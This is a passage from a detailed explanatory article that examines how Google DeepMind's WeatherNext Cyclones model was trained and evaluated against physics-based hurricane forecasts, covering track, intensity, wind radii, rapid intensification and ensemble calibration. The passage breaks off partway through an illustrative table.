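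| 3 | ERA5 | 0.25° | 6 hours | 32,000 | All but the cyclone output |
| 4 | ERA5 | 0.25° | 6 hours | 5,000 | Cyclone output only |
| 5 | ERA5 | 0.25° | 6 hours | 20,000 | All |
| 6 | Operational analyses | 0.25° | 6 hours | 18,000 | All |

Nearly 90% of the updates take place on the 1-degree grid, which has a sixteenth as many points as the finer grid and takes far less computation. The storm records are added late in training. A caption in the supplementary information lists them from stage 3, but the cyclone output is not trained until stage 4, and the authors mention only stages 4 to 6 in their replies. If the records are used only in those three stages, they play a part in 43,000 of 575,000 updates. By then the network already forecasts weather well, and stage 4 gives the new output layers time to improve before their errors can disturb the rest of the network.

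Before stage 6, the network predicts a single step from real data. In stage 6, it also learns to predict from its own earlier forecasts, as it must when used for real forecasting. This stage begins with 8,000 single-step updates, followed by 4,000 updates in which the network predicts two steps in a row. The number of steps then increases one at a time from three to eight, with 1,000 updates at each length. The score is the unweighted average over all the steps, and each update accounts for how an early error affects later steps.

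The sources disagree about how far ahead the model forecasts during training. In a reply to the referees, the authors wrote that they train on 3 days. The preprint and the table of stages in the supplementary information both give a maximum of eight six-hour steps, or two days. Two days is almost certainly right, which would make a 15-day forecast more than seven times as long as any in training.

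Multi-step training was useful but not essential. Alet and colleagues tested a smaller, weather-only network trained on single steps alone, and it still beat GenCast on more than 90% of the weather targets. Training on up to eight steps raised that to 99%. A few of the single-step version's forecasts also broke down into unphysical states at long lead times, which the researchers did not see in the versions with eight-step training.

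Training one network took about four days and 560 TPU-days, equivalent to 560 of Google's TPU chips running for a day. All four networks took about 2,240 TPU-days. The weather-only version took 490 TPU-days per network, so adding cyclone data increased the computing required by about a seventh.

### What the storm records added

The authors had defended using a single network by saying that storm records are scarce. During peer review, they added two ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes.

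The authors compared intensity errors in the co-trained model's cyclone maps with those from a "decoupled approach", which applies the conventional tracker TempestExtremes to a weather forecast. Co-training reduced the error substantially. This was almost inevitable because the decoupled approach wasn't trained on storm records, so the result doesn't show that a single network needs to predict both weather and storms.

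The ablation on position is a cleaner test. The researchers trained a weather-only model with the same design and schedule, then ran TempestExtremes on both models' weather forecasts and ignored the cyclone maps, so any difference had to come from the storm records' effect on the weather forecast itself. The co-trained model had the smaller position error. The researchers wrote in one reply that co-training "significantly reduces position error" and in another that it "slightly improves" the tracks. Both can be true if "significantly" is meant statistically, since a small difference can be too consistent to attribute to chance. For weather in general, they found the two models extremely similar, with an advantage for co-training that was within the normal variation between runs.

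The study concludes that joint training creates "a meaningful coupling" between weather and cyclones. This overstates how much the storm records improve the weather forecast. The more important claim is that the weather data help the network forecast intensity, but neither ablation isolates that effect.

The difficulties of using a separate network for intensity give some support to training one network on both weather and storm records. *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* (2025) reports that networks trained to estimate intensity directly from ERA5 have difficulty with forecasts from an AI weather model, because those fields differ from the ones used in training. WeatherNext Cyclones should have less difficulty, because from the second step of a multi-step training exercise it estimates each storm's strength from its own forecast weather, and the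 training score corrects those estimates against the best track. Developers could also train a separate intensity network on forecasts, so this supports training on forecast fields more than it supports sharing a network.

### Can separate scores produce realistic weather?

CRPS scores each variable at each grid point separately. The referee who asked for proof that the maps were realistic also worried that winds might not fit the pressure field and that long forecasts might slowly drift away from plausible weather.

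This could happen even with the wind at a single point. Suppose the wind will blow at 20 metres per second either due east or due north, with equal chance. The eastward component is then either 20 or 0, and so is the northward one. An ensemble that gets the odds right for each component but pairs them at random has no wind in a quarter of its members and 28 metres per second in another quarter. Half its members therefore have the wrong wind speed, even though its CRPS for each component is perfect.

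The researchers checked for such faults using quantities that are not scored in training. In the preprint, the weather-only model's CRPS was on average 4.8% better than GenCast's for wind speed, calculated from the two wind components, and 7.8% better for the difference in geopotential between two pressure levels. That difference reflects the temperature of the air between the levels, which matters for a cyclone's warm core. Both gains were largest at short lead times and shrank to 1–2% at long ones.

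The model outperformed GenCast by an average of 6.5% at single points, 8.7% for area averages and 7.5% for area maxima. If it had achieved its accuracy at single points by producing unrealistic spatial patterns, its lead should have shrunk over wider areas.

This realism does not depend on multi-step training, because the smaller network trained only on single steps also generally outperformed GenCast on these tests. Multi-step training might still have contributed, since an incoherent map at one step would spoil the next. The authors' best guess at the cause remains the small number of random values that drive each forecast.

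They also compared power spectra, which split a weather map into waves of different lengths and measure the strength of each. AI weather models often produce blurred forecasts, which lack the short waves. The model's spectra mostly matched those of the analyses, even after 15 days. The smoother fields had some excess at short wavelengths, including a spike near 100 km caused by the network's mesh, but the excess was tiny compared with the main signal. Power spectra don't show whether the waves are in the right places.

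The most relevant evidence for cyclones is that TempestExtremes located storms in the model's weather about as well as the learned cyclone maps did. TempestExtremes detects a storm only if a pressure minimum and a warm core occur together and persist from step to step, which would seldom happen if pressure and temperature varied independently. The referee had also asked about the physical balance between fields and about stability in long forecasts. The new tests don't measure balance directly, and the authors left forecasts beyond 15 days to future work. The referee called the concerns "mostly addressed", which seems fair for a model whose forecasts stop at 15 days.

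### Why a coarse grid is enough

Hurricane modellers have long considered a fine grid the main way to get good intensity forecasts. Google DeepMind writes that its model needs only 28 km data, "100x coarser than traditional models", but doesn't show the calculation. That is 14 times coarser along each side, and about 200 times coarser by area, than the 2 km inner grid of HAFS, the US hurricane model. It is about 3 times coarser along each side, and about 10 times coarser by area, than the 9 km grid of ENS. No comparison with the study's main baselines gives 100, so the number is best taken as a rough order of magnitude by area.

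The study does not explain why such coarse data are enough, although the network's use of every atmospheric variable shows where the information might be. Part of the answer may be the storm's surroundings. Warm water and moist air favour strengthening, while winds that change sharply with height tend to tear a storm apart, and all of these show up well at 28 km. Forecasters have used statistical models based on such conditions for decades.

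The data may also contain more detail than the grid spacing suggests. ECMWF computes its operational analysis at about 9 km before it is transferred to the coarser grid, so values such as a storm's central pressure partly reflect the finer calculation. The model therefore still depends indirectly on ECMWF's high-resolution system.

If the coarse grid were a serious handicap, it should show in the most violent hurricanes, whose winds peak in a narrow ring. After a referee's prompting, the authors checked whether the model's lead over HAFS varied with the actual strength of the storm, and found no significant correlation at one, three or five days. The model's errors do grow with intensity, but apparently no faster than those of HAFS, which has a 2 km grid. This makes it less likely that the good average comes only from weak storms, but the lack of a significant correlation is weak evidence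 that the lead is the same at every intensity.

The researchers also trained a smaller version on a 1-degree grid, with points about 111 km apart, so the 120 km disc around a storm holds only about four grid points. Google DeepMind says this version "also shows great performance", but the supplementary information describes it as a lightweight demonstration that does not reflect the skill of the full model. Hugging Face's *WeatherNext 2 Mini*, the documentation for kashif's port, lists one network with 57 million parameters, compared with four networks of 184 million each in the full model.

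In a single six-hour step from the Milton start, the small version's error in geopotential at 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 km up, was a quarter larger than the full model's. This is only one case, and it measures error in the weather, not in the hurricane's strength. The full model also had an advantage because it had trained on that day. Even a thorough comparison of the two versions would not show how much the grid's resolution matters, because they also differ in size and number of networks. Testing that would require two models that differ only in resolution.

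## The test on storms of 2023 and 2024

The researchers measured the one-day gain by forecasting the 2023 and 2024 seasons in retrospect. They retrained the model for each season, using only data from earlier years. In the peer review file of *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, they explain that a weather service would also retrain the model after each season, and that nothing else changed between the two versions. They pooled the scores from both years to get a larger sample.

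Training only on earlier years keeps the test storms out of the training data. But results can still make a model look better than it is if its developers try many designs and keep whichever does best on the test storms. Alet and colleagues avoided this with the weather-only version by using 2022 for development and fixing the design before they tested it on 2023. The comparison with GenCast was on equal terms, since GenCast's forecasts for each year come from a version trained on data up to the start of that year.

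### Which forecasts count

The study scores forecasts by the NHC's rules, which Cangialosi and Martinez (2025) explain in *Forecast Verification Report*. Intensity error is the absolute difference, in knots, between the forecast intensity and the best-track intensity. A forecast counts only if the best track lists the system as a tropical or subtropical cyclone both when the forecast starts and at the time it predicts. This excludes disturbances that have not yet organised and storms that have become ordinary mid-latitude lows.

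The study also scores a lead time only if every model in the comparison forecasts that the storm will still exist then, so all the models are compared on the same storms at the same times. Otherwise, differences between storms could outweigh differences between models. For example, the National Hurricane Center's official three-day intensity forecasts for the Atlantic had an average error of 10.4 knots in 2023 and 13.1 knots in 2024. Cangialosi and Martinez found the intensity of the 2024 storms notably harder to predict than usual, so the larger error does not necessarily mean the forecasters had become worse.

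An ensemble's forecast position is the centre of its members' positions, and its forecast intensity is the average of their intensities. Both use only the members that still contain the storm, which must make up at least 30% of the ensemble (15 members out of 50).

The NHC's archive has HAFS forecasts only for the North Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, so every comparison that includes HAFS covers only those two basins. The comparison with a wider set of global physics-based models is also limited to those basins. ENS and WeatherNext Cyclones forecast storms everywhere, and the researchers also compared them across all ocean basins.

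This table gives the number of forecasts used in each comparison in the two American basins. The counts for wind radii come from the authors' replies to reviewers and apply to the manuscript under review.

| Comparison | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global physics-based models | 720 | 534 | 390 | 148 | 103 |
| Regional hurricane models | 718 | 530 | 390 | 292 | 216 |
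| ENS and HAFS, 34-knot radii | 695 | 523 | 386 | 285 | 201 |
| ENS and HAFS, 50-knot radii | 410 | 325 | 238 | 169 | 110 |
| ENS and HAFS, 64-knot radii | 247 | 171 | 127 | 101 | 65 |

HAFS forecasts stop after about five and a half days, and the researchers continue the comparison without them. The number of forecasts of 34-knot radii therefore rises again, from 201 at five days to 272 at six. The sharp drop in the top row after three days probably occurs because some of the global models' daily runs end before the fourth day.

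One referee noticed that the authors claimed forecasts up to 15 days ahead in the abstract but gave little evidence beyond five days in the text. The authors replied that few cyclones last longer than seven days, that ENS's cyclone tracks stop at ten days, and that only their comparison of general weather extends to 15. The study therefore doesn't test the model's cyclone forecasts beyond ten days.

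The counts in the table also overstate the amount of evidence. A storm that lasts ten days can supply 40 overlapping forecasts, and if a model gets the steering winds wrong in one of them, the next few will probably have the same error. To test for significance, the researchers redrew their sample 1,000 times, picking whole cyclones at random with repeats allowed, and recalculated the difference between two models each time. A lead that depends on two or three lucky storms disappears in many of these redraws because those storms are often missing.

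### Forecasts that arrive on time

Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center (NHC) begin each forecast at a fixed time, such as 12:00 UTC, and publish it three hours later. Most physics-based models take longer than that. In an example from Cangialosi and Martinez, the US global model (GFS) finishes its 12:00 run at about 16:00, an hour after the official forecast comes out. Forecasters therefore take the 06:00 run and shift it so that its forecast for 12:00 matches the storm's observed position and intensity at that time. These early forecasts date from 1994, according to the NHC, and the study uses them for its main comparisons.

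Suppose the 06:00 run places the storm 30 km too far west at 12:00, with winds of 85 knots instead of the observed 95. The simplest version of the method moves the rest of the track 30 km east and adds 10 knots to every later intensity. The 72-hour forecast from 12:00 then comes from hour 78 of the 06:00 run.

This adjustment is especially useful for WeatherNext Cyclones because its network never receives the storm's observed intensity, which the adjustment adds afterwards. The published scores therefore measure the network and the adjustment together, the same combination a forecaster would use.

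The researchers assumed a six-hour delay for both ENS and their own model, which favours ENS. According to the supplementary information to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, ENS arrives too late to be used with that delay, so forecasters usually work with a run that is 12 hours old. In real use, the gap between the two models should be somewhat wider than the study reports.

### The competing models

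ENS is the main benchmark for track, and HAFS for intensity and wind radii. The researchers also tested the model against ECMWF's single high-resolution run (HRES), the US global ensemble (GEFS) and three other US regional models (HAFS-B, HWRF and HMON). WeatherNext Cyclones had smaller track errors than any of them at every lead time, and smaller intensity errors at almost every one.

ENS was a reasonable choice as the main standard, because its track errors were slightly smaller than those of GEFS throughout and smaller than those of HRES from three and a half days onward. The study's wider set of comparisons leaves out the single run of the GFS, which Cangialosi and Martinez found had the best tracks at four and five days of the individual models they compared for the 2024 Atlantic season. The NHC's official forecasts beat all the models in that comparison at the same lead times, with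 an average error of 213 km at five days. A large gain over ENS therefore doesn't by itself show that Google DeepMind's model would have beaten the forecasters.

GenCast's raw forecasts greatly underestimate a cyclone's winds, so the researchers had to correct them before using GenCast as a standard for intensity. They estimated the maximum wind from the storm's central pressure, using a formula published in 1977 for the western North Pacific, and adjusted the formula's settings to make the estimates more accurate. This works because a deeper low usually has stronger winds, and a coarse grid represents the low better than it represents the narrow ring of peak wind.

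One referee questioned whether the researchers should modify a competitor at all, and asked for results with and without the correction. The researchers added both. The correction clearly reduced GenCast's errors, which made the test harder for the new model. Another referee suggested a more recent formula. The researchers said they lacked the time, and did not expect a newer one to make GenCast or ENS outperform HAFS.

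### Track and intensity errors

In Google DeepMind's charts of yearly averages, the model's three-day track error was near 100 km from 2023 to 2025. Google DeepMind's *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (2025) reports that the model's five-day forecasts for the North Atlantic and eastern North Pacific in 2023 and 2024 were on average 140 km closer to the storms' true positions than those of ENS. They were about as accurate as ENS's three-and-a-half-day forecasts.

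Those five-day figures come from an initial evaluation made before the tracker upgrade of September 2025, but they should still be a good guide because the upgrade changed the tracks little. They also give a rough estimate of how much the generous timing helped ENS. If its error grows by 140 km in a day and a half, another six hours of delay would add a little over 20 km.

A team at CIRA led by Kate Musgrave evaluated the model before the 2025 season. Google DeepMind quotes the team as finding "comparable or greater skill than the best operational models for track and intensity". Musgrave later became a co-author of the *Nature* paper, so the evaluation came from close collaborators.

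The 2025 preprint adds a comparison with GenCast. On the storms of 2023, the weather-only version matched GenCast's track accuracy about 24 hours further ahead, at lead times from three to five and a half days. Part of that gain came from the tracking software, which works better with a position every six hours than with GenCast's position every 12. When the researchers ran a version of their model with 12-hour steps, it still beat GenCast from two days onwards, by a margin that grew with lead time.

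Google DeepMind's charts show a three-day intensity error of about 11 knots. The NHC's official errors were similar, at 10.4 and 13.1 knots, although the samples differ and the official figures cover only the Atlantic. An error of 11 knots is often enough to put a hurricane in the wrong category, since Category 2 spans only 13 knots.

The researchers also mapped where each model did better. WeatherNext Cyclones beat ENS fairly evenly across the world's oceans for both track and intensity, and was much worse in only a few places. The map of track errors against HAFS looks similar, but the map of intensity errors has many more places where HAFS did better. The researchers found no clear link between the models' relative performance and ocean basin or distance from land. One referee thought that WeatherNext Cyclones improved position forecasts most when storms changed direction, but the researchers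 did not test this. Such an improvement would be valuable because a turn often determines where a storm hits land.

Strong storms remain harder to forecast. In their replies, the authors report a correlation of 0.38 to 0.50 between a storm's actual intensity and the size of the model's intensity error, so differences in storm intensity account for roughly 14–25% of the variation in the errors. The model's advantage over HAFS showed no such correlation with intensity.

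The model's track errors were almost unrelated to its intensity errors, with correlations between −0.12 and 0.10, so an accurate track forecast doesn't indicate that the intensity forecast is also accurate.

### Wind radii

Wind radii are harder to score because many storms have no winds above a given threshold. A tropical storm with winds of 55 knots has no 64-knot winds, so a model that forecasts none gets an error of zero. If a sample has many such cases, every model gets a low average error, which is a poor measure of how well it predicts the size of hurricanes.

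The authors considered counting these zeros but chose the NHC's method, which scores a radius only when both the real storm and the forecast exceed the threshold. They also decided to feature the 34-knot radii instead of the 64-knot radii used in their first manuscript, because more storms have 34-knot radii. According to their replies, they made both choices before seeing the results. In the paired test, WeatherNext Cyclones was more accurate at every lead time except one day.

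The NHC's method has a drawback for ensembles. If 20 of 50 members predict hurricane-force winds and the storm does become a hurricane, only those 20 determine the forecast 64-knot radius. The other 30 don't worsen the model's radius score, although their low winds do count in its intensity score.

In June 2025, Google DeepMind described the model's wind radii as only "comparable with physics-based baselines". The tracker upgrade helped the radii a great deal, so it probably accounts for much of the later improvement.

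Cangialosi and Martinez warn that forecasters usually lack enough surface observations to analyse a storm's wind field accurately over much of the Atlantic and nearly all of the eastern Pacific, the two basins with the best records in the world. The study can therefore show that its radii agree better with the analysts' estimates, but those estimates may not be close to the storm's true size.

The model also predicts the radius of maximum wind, the distance from the centre to the strongest winds. A referee asked for results on this radius because it affects storm surge. The authors left it out of the paper because the archive has fewer values for it and they doubted the accuracy of those values. The early version of HAFS doesn't include the radius. For their reply, the authors shifted the later HAFS forecasts themselves and found that their model predicted the radius better than HAFS and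 ENS at all lead times, but they were "not comfortable" adding this result to the manuscript.

### What a gain of one day means

A lead-time gain compares the times at which two models reach the same average error. If the older model has error E at lead time T, and the new model reaches the same error at a later lead time T′, the gain is T′ − T. In this invented example, the errors are in kilometres:

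| Lead time | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 96 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older model | 60 | 100 | 150 | 210 |
| New model | 45 | 70 | 100 | 160 |

The new model's error at 72 hours equals the older model's at 48 hours, so the gain is 24 hours. The older model's error at 72 hours is 150 km, which falls between the new model's errors of 100 km at 72 hours and 160 km at 96 hours. By linear interpolation, the new model reaches 150 km at 92 hours, so the gain is 20 hours. The gain between two models can therefore vary with lead time, and "a day" is a rounded summary of the gains across lead times.

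The number of hours gained also depends on how fast errors grow, so equal gains for track and intensity can represent very different improvements in accuracy. Track errors keep rising for days, so gaining a day requires a large reduction in error. Intensity errors level off. In 2024, the NHC's official Atlantic intensity errors were 11.4 knots at two days, 13.1 at three and 13.7 at four, so a model could gain a day on the three-day forecast by reducing the error by 1.7 knots.

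Google DeepMind writes that the model can "give an extra day of warning", but the result is about average forecast accuracy. A better model does not change the NHC's 36-hour rule for hurricane warnings. It can help forecasters draw the warning area more accurately or give them enough confidence to speak about a threat earlier, but the tests on past storms did not measure either effect.

### The comparison with a decade of progress

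Google DeepMind says the gain equals about ten years of meteorological progress. To check this for tracks, the researchers compared ENS's improvement over a decade with the new model's gain over ENS on the storms of 2023 and 2024. For intensity, they used HWRF because it has the longest continuous record of the US hurricane models.

| Comparison | Error at which they measured the gain | Gain in lead time | Reduction in error |
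| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ENS, later decade against earlier | 300 km | 22 hours | 65 km |
| WeatherNext Cyclones against ENS | 300 km | 27 hours | 100 km |
| HWRF, 2019–2024 against 2009–2014 | 15 knots | 31 hours | not given |
| WeatherNext Cyclones against HWRF | 15 knots | 40 hours | 4 knots |

Dividing 27 hours by 22 gives about 1.2 decades of progress for track, and dividing 40 hours by 31 gives about 1.3 decades for intensity. Both comparisons use forecasts without the early adjustment. The track comparison is global, while the intensity comparison covers the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific.

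The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that a single error level can represent the whole curve and that past progress was steady. The second assumption is doubtful for intensity, because official forecasts barely improved for 40 years and then improved quickly. At the pace before 2010, the same gain would equal many decades of progress. HWRF, which HAFS has replaced, is also a weaker baseline than the best current model, so the 40 hours should not be read as the gain over HAFS.

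The model's gain adds to the past decade of physics-based work and does not make that work unnecessary. The authors say the model benefited from the same advances as ENS, because it learned from ECMWF's analyses and starts its forecasts from them. With the observations and data assimilation of 2013, it would presumably forecast much less well.

### Objections to the scoring

One referee called it unfair to compare the mean of an ensemble with a single run of HAFS, which gets no benefit from averaging. The authors replied that forecasters use ensemble means in practice and that the NHC scores them alongside single runs. They also wrote that the supplementary material shows results for individual members. In the published supplementary information, they acknowledge the "systematic advantage" and defend the choice, but they give no scores for individual members.

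A rough calculation suggests that in a well-calibrated ensemble, a single member's error is about 40% larger than the error of the ensemble mean. In such an ensemble, the real storm behaves like one more member. If the members scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of s, the real storm typically lies about s from the mean too. Because a single member and the real storm both deviate from the mean, the typical distance between them is √(s² + s²), or about 1.4s.

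At the lead time where HWRF's intensity forecasts are off by an average of 15 knots, the new model's are off by 11. A 40% increase would raise the new model's error to about 15.5 knots. If its intensity forecasts are well calibrated, averaging could therefore explain all of its advantage over HWRF, and perhaps over HAFS.

The advantage is still real for forecasters, because running 50 copies of HAFS for every forecast would take too much computing power. But the result may reflect how little computing power the AI model needs more than how well it can simulate one storm. The track result against ENS is safer, since it compares one ensemble mean with another. The study's probability scores also compare whole ensembles.

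Another referee argued that the paired test favours cautious systems. A model that loses track of difficult storms isn't scored on them, so it can look excellent by forecasting the rest well. The referee asked for each model's hit rate, the share of real storms that it forecasts. The authors declined because weather services do not run regional models for every storm, and each missing run would count as a miss. They pointed to a separate test of wind and track probabilities, in which a missed storm lowers the score. This is a good answer for the comparison with ENS, but it doesn't fully address the objection for HAFS. The researchers could have calculated a hit rate using only the occasions when HAFS ran.

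Using only US-reported values avoids mixing wind definitions, but it may favour WeatherNext Cyclones, which also learned from those values. If US analysts tend to rate a certain kind of storm 5 knots too high, the network can learn to do the same and score well, while a physics-based model that forecasts the true wind would receive an error of 5 knots. The adjustment to the observed intensity reduces this effect in early forecasts, since it moves every model's forecast towards the analysts' current estimate.

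Differences in record quality between basins could cause a similar problem. A referee asked whether the model might apply patterns from the well-observed North Atlantic to the Indian Ocean, where they might not hold. The authors called the concern valid and replied that the weather data are equally good everywhere and that the model improved on ENS in all basins. Random errors in a basin's records would not explain such an improvement, because they add to both models' errors, but systematic errors could, because the network learns them and ENS doesn't. Systematic errors are a much greater concern for intensity and size than for position, since a storm's centre is usually easier to locate than its strongest wind.

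Cangialosi and Martinez explain that the best track is a deliberately smoothed path, which can differ by 5–10 miles (8–16 km) or more from the known position of a hurricane's eye. Small differences between models in the first hours therefore mean little, but a gap of 140 km at five days is far too large to come from smoothing.

### General weather

The researchers also compared the model with ENS on ordinary weather throughout 2023. They scored forecasts of temperature, wind, pressure, humidity and other variables at various heights, up to 15 days ahead. WeatherNext Cyclones had a better CRPS than ENS for 99.2% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time, by 10.8% on average and 27.6% at most. It was strong at all lead times, whereas GenCast had been weaker than ENS at short ones.

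For forecasts up to ten days ahead, the network's average gain in accuracy was equivalent to 26.2 hours of extra lead time over ENS and 18.8 hours over GenCast. The study scored the forecasts against ECMWF's operational analysis, the same data the network had been trained to reproduce. This may favour the network a little in the first day or two, when forecast errors are small and any biases in the analysis make up a larger share of them.

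The 26.2-hour gain for general weather is close to the 27-hour gain for cyclone tracks, although the two come from different scores. Similar gains would be expected if the better tracks come mainly from better forecasts of the large-scale winds that steer the storms. The preprint supports the same explanation, because the version that beat GenCast's tracks by about a day was trained without any storm records.

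## Rapid intensification and the 1,000-member ensemble

A model can have a small average intensity error and still miss most cases of rapid intensification, because few forecasts involve one. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) records 23 episodes in the 2025 Atlantic season. These cases made up about 10% of all forecasts, an unusually large share.

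The ensemble mean is a poor guide to rapid intensification. Suppose 20 of 50 members strengthen a storm by 40 knots in a day and the other 30 strengthen it by 5 knots. The mean rise is 19 knots, short of the 30 that define rapid intensification, even though the ensemble probability is 40%. For this test, the researchers therefore counted the members that predicted rapid intensification instead of averaging all of them.

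### Turning members into a yes or no

The ensemble's probability of rapid intensification is the share of members in which the storm rapidly intensifies. To turn this into a yes-or-no forecast, a forecaster picks a threshold, such as 30% of the members, and predicts rapid intensification whenever the share reaches it. A hit is a prediction of rapid intensification that comes true, a false alarm is one that doesn't, and a miss is rapid intensification that wasn't predicted.

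The probability of detection is the share of real cases that the model forecast, or hits divided by hits plus misses. The success ratio is the share of "yes" forecasts that came true, or hits divided by hits plus false alarms. Machine learning researchers call these recall and precision. The critical success index counts both kinds of mistake by dividing hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. All three ignore correct "no" forecasts, because a model that never forecast rapid intensification would still be correct about 90% of the time.

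In this invented example, an ensemble of 50 makes 100 forecasts, and the storm intensifies rapidly in 10 of them:

| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Probability of detection | Success ratio | Critical success index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 members (10%) | 8 | 2 | 12 | 80% | 40% | 0.36 |
| 15 members (30%) | 6 | 4 | 4 | 60% | 60% | 0.43 |
| 30 members (60%) | 3 | 7 | 1 | 30% | 75% | 0.27 |

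Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. The critical success index is highest at 30% here, but an emergency manager who fears a miss far more than a false alarm would still do better with a 10% threshold.

### The comparison with physics-based models

A single HAFS run either forecasts rapid intensification or doesn't, so HAFS has one probability of detection and one success ratio. The ensemble has a pair of these scores for every probability threshold, and the pairs form a curve. In the peer review file of *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, the authors conclude that their model "often achieves a better precision for the same level of recall" than the leading operational models.

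The authors chose the modest word "often" after a referee found the improvement hard to see in their chart. The referee also suggested showing fewer thresholds, with labels, but the authors kept them all to avoid picking out favourable values. They were right to, because a forecaster has to choose a threshold before the season, without knowing which one will turn out best.

Like the study's other comparisons with HAFS, this one covers only the two American basins and leaves out the western North Pacific, the world's most active. Another referee had independently tested Google's live forecasts and reported that they estimated the probability of rapid intensification better than existing models did. That is encouraging, because live forecasts are a harder test, but the referee gave no figures.

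The NHC's forecasters are harder to beat than the physics-based models. Cangialosi and colleagues found that, in both basins, the official forecasts for storms that intensified rapidly in 2023–2025 had a higher probability of detection and critical success index than the real-time guidance they examined. Google's model was available for only part of the 2025 season, so this result mainly applies to the older guidance.

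*AIFS-TC* (2026) offers a more direct comparison. It tests a correction for the intensity forecasts of AIFS, ECMWF's AI weather model, and includes FNV3, Google DeepMind's live cyclone model. The average intensity errors in cases of rapid intensification were:

| Forecast | Average error (knots) |
| --- | --- |
| AIFS without correction | 71.1 |
| FNV3 | 23.8 |
| AIFS with correction | 20.9 |
| NHC official forecast | 20.1 |

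The corrected AIFS did not differ significantly from either FNV3 or the official forecast. All the models and the human forecasters predicted winds that were too low on average. The uncorrected AIFS did badly because it takes wind speeds from a coarse map, and Google's model clearly avoids that failure. But its error of nearly 24 knots is still more than a full hurricane category, and the results give no evidence that it does better than a simple correction or a skilled forecaster. The measure covers only cases in which rapid intensification occurred, so it does not penalize a model for predicting it too often.

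### Why only the first 24 hours

The study scores rapid intensification only over the first 24 hours of each forecast. A referee pointed out that other researchers score it at any lead time. The authors replied that they were following the NHC's procedure, as described by Cangialosi and Martinez, and changed their wording so that it no longer suggested later hours could not be scored.

The restriction makes the results comparable with the NHC's, but it excludes the cases where an early forecast would help most. A storm that begins to intensify rapidly on the second day of the forecast could go from a minor to a major hurricane between the NHC's 36-hour warning and landfall, and the study does not measure how well the model predicts this. Freedman reported for CNN that the model gave forecasters unusually high confidence in Hurricane Melissa's rapid intensification, but one storm is too few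 to measure the model's skill.

Other researchers are trying to predict rapid intensification earlier. *Predicting hurricane rapid intensification further in advance*, a news release from UCAR, a US consortium for atmospheric research, describes a statistical method by Rozoff and colleagues that estimates the probability of rapid intensification from the output of the US global ensemble. They fitted the method to forecasts the ensemble made between 2019 and 2024.

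### Calibration

A probability is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that events forecast with a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. The invented ensemble above passes this check. Lowering its threshold from 30% to 10% adds ten yes forecasts with probabilities between those values, and two of the ten come true.

The usual check for a quantity such as position is the spread–skill ratio, which is the average spread of the members around their mean divided by the average error of that mean. A ratio near 1 means that the spread is about right. A lower ratio means that the members are too close together, making the ensemble overconfident, and a higher ratio means that they are too spread out.

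According to a referee's summary of the first manuscript, the model's track forecasts were about as well calibrated as those of ENS. The next sentence implied that the model was better calibrated, and the authors reworded that sentence after the referee noticed the contradiction. The safer reading is that the two are about equally well calibrated.

If two ensembles are equally well calibrated, the one with smaller errors is more useful. At the lead time where ENS has an average track error of 300 km, WeatherNext Cyclones has an average error of about 200 km. If both ensembles have a spread-to-error ratio of 1, the new model's members also spread about a third less. A circle with a radius one third smaller has less than half the area, so a forecaster could rule out much more coastline without becoming overconfident.

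The spread–skill ratio compares an ensemble's average spread with its average error, so it doesn't measure whether the spread is larger for storms with larger errors. Suppose the forecast for one storm is off by 50 km and the forecast for another by 150 km. An ensemble with a spread of 100 km for both storms has a ratio of exactly 1. An ensemble with spreads of 50 and 150 km has the same ratio, but only this second ensemble shows which forecast is less reliable.

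The researchers therefore also used a position energy score, which works like CRPS but uses distances on the globe instead of differences between numbers. The score applies to each forecast separately, so an ensemble scores better if it widens on difficult days. This matters particularly for WeatherNext Cyclones because the network receives no information about the quality of its starting analysis and might get the spread right only on average.

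### Why 1,000 members

In 2025 the live system produced 50 forecasts at a time. Google DeepMind raised this to 1,000 for 2026 to capture "rare but consequential scenarios like rapid intensification events".

If an outcome has probability p in each member and the members are independent, the chance that at least one of N members shows it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 1% and N = 50, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. No member would show the outcome in the other 61% of cases.

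| Chance of the outcome in each member | Appears at least once in 50 | Appears at least once in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 99% | almost always |
| 5% | 92% | almost always |
| 1% | 39% | almost always |
| 0.1% | 5% | 63% |

A small ensemble also gives only rough probabilities for the events it does detect. With 50 members, the lowest probability it can give above zero is 2%, and an estimate of a 10% chance is typically off by about 4 percentage points. With 1,000 members, the typical error falls to about 1 point.

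When a storm has an ordinary 10% chance of rapid intensification, 50 members will nearly always include a few cases, so rapid intensification is not the best general argument for the larger ensemble. The extra members matter more when the chance is much lower, or when forecasting for one place, such as whether hurricane-force winds will reach a certain town in a week's time. For that to happen, the storm must take a particular track and be strong and large enough, and each condition reduces the number of members that qualify.

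Adding members makes the estimate of the model's probability more precise, but it can't correct that probability. If the model gives an outcome a 1% chance when the true chance is 3%, the outcome would still appear in about 1% of a million members. All 1,000 members start from the same analyses and come from the same four networks, so they share any errors common to those analyses and networks.

### What a small probability is worth

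Relative economic value measures how useful a forecast is to someone deciding whether to protect against a loss. Preparing costs C, and a user who hasn't prepared loses L if the event happens. If the event has probability p, the expected loss without preparation is p × L, so preparing is worthwhile when p is greater than C/L, the cost/loss ratio. A company that can spend $1,000 to move equipment worth $1 million has a ratio of 0.001 and should act on any chance above 0.1%.

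The score compares the user's total expense E with two extremes:

value = (E without a forecast − E with the forecast) / (E without a forecast − E with a perfect forecast)

Without a forecast, the user knows only how often the event happens in the long run, and either always prepares or never does, whichever is cheaper. A value of 0 means the forecast is worth no more than that knowledge, and 1 means it is as good as a perfect forecast.

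Suppose the company faces 10,000 decisions. In 1,000 of them the chance of damaging wind is 1%, and in the rest it is zero, so the wind comes 10 times. The company uses a perfectly calibrated ensemble and prepares if even one member shows the wind. On average, the results are:

| Basis for deciding | Times prepared | Losses | Total expense | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
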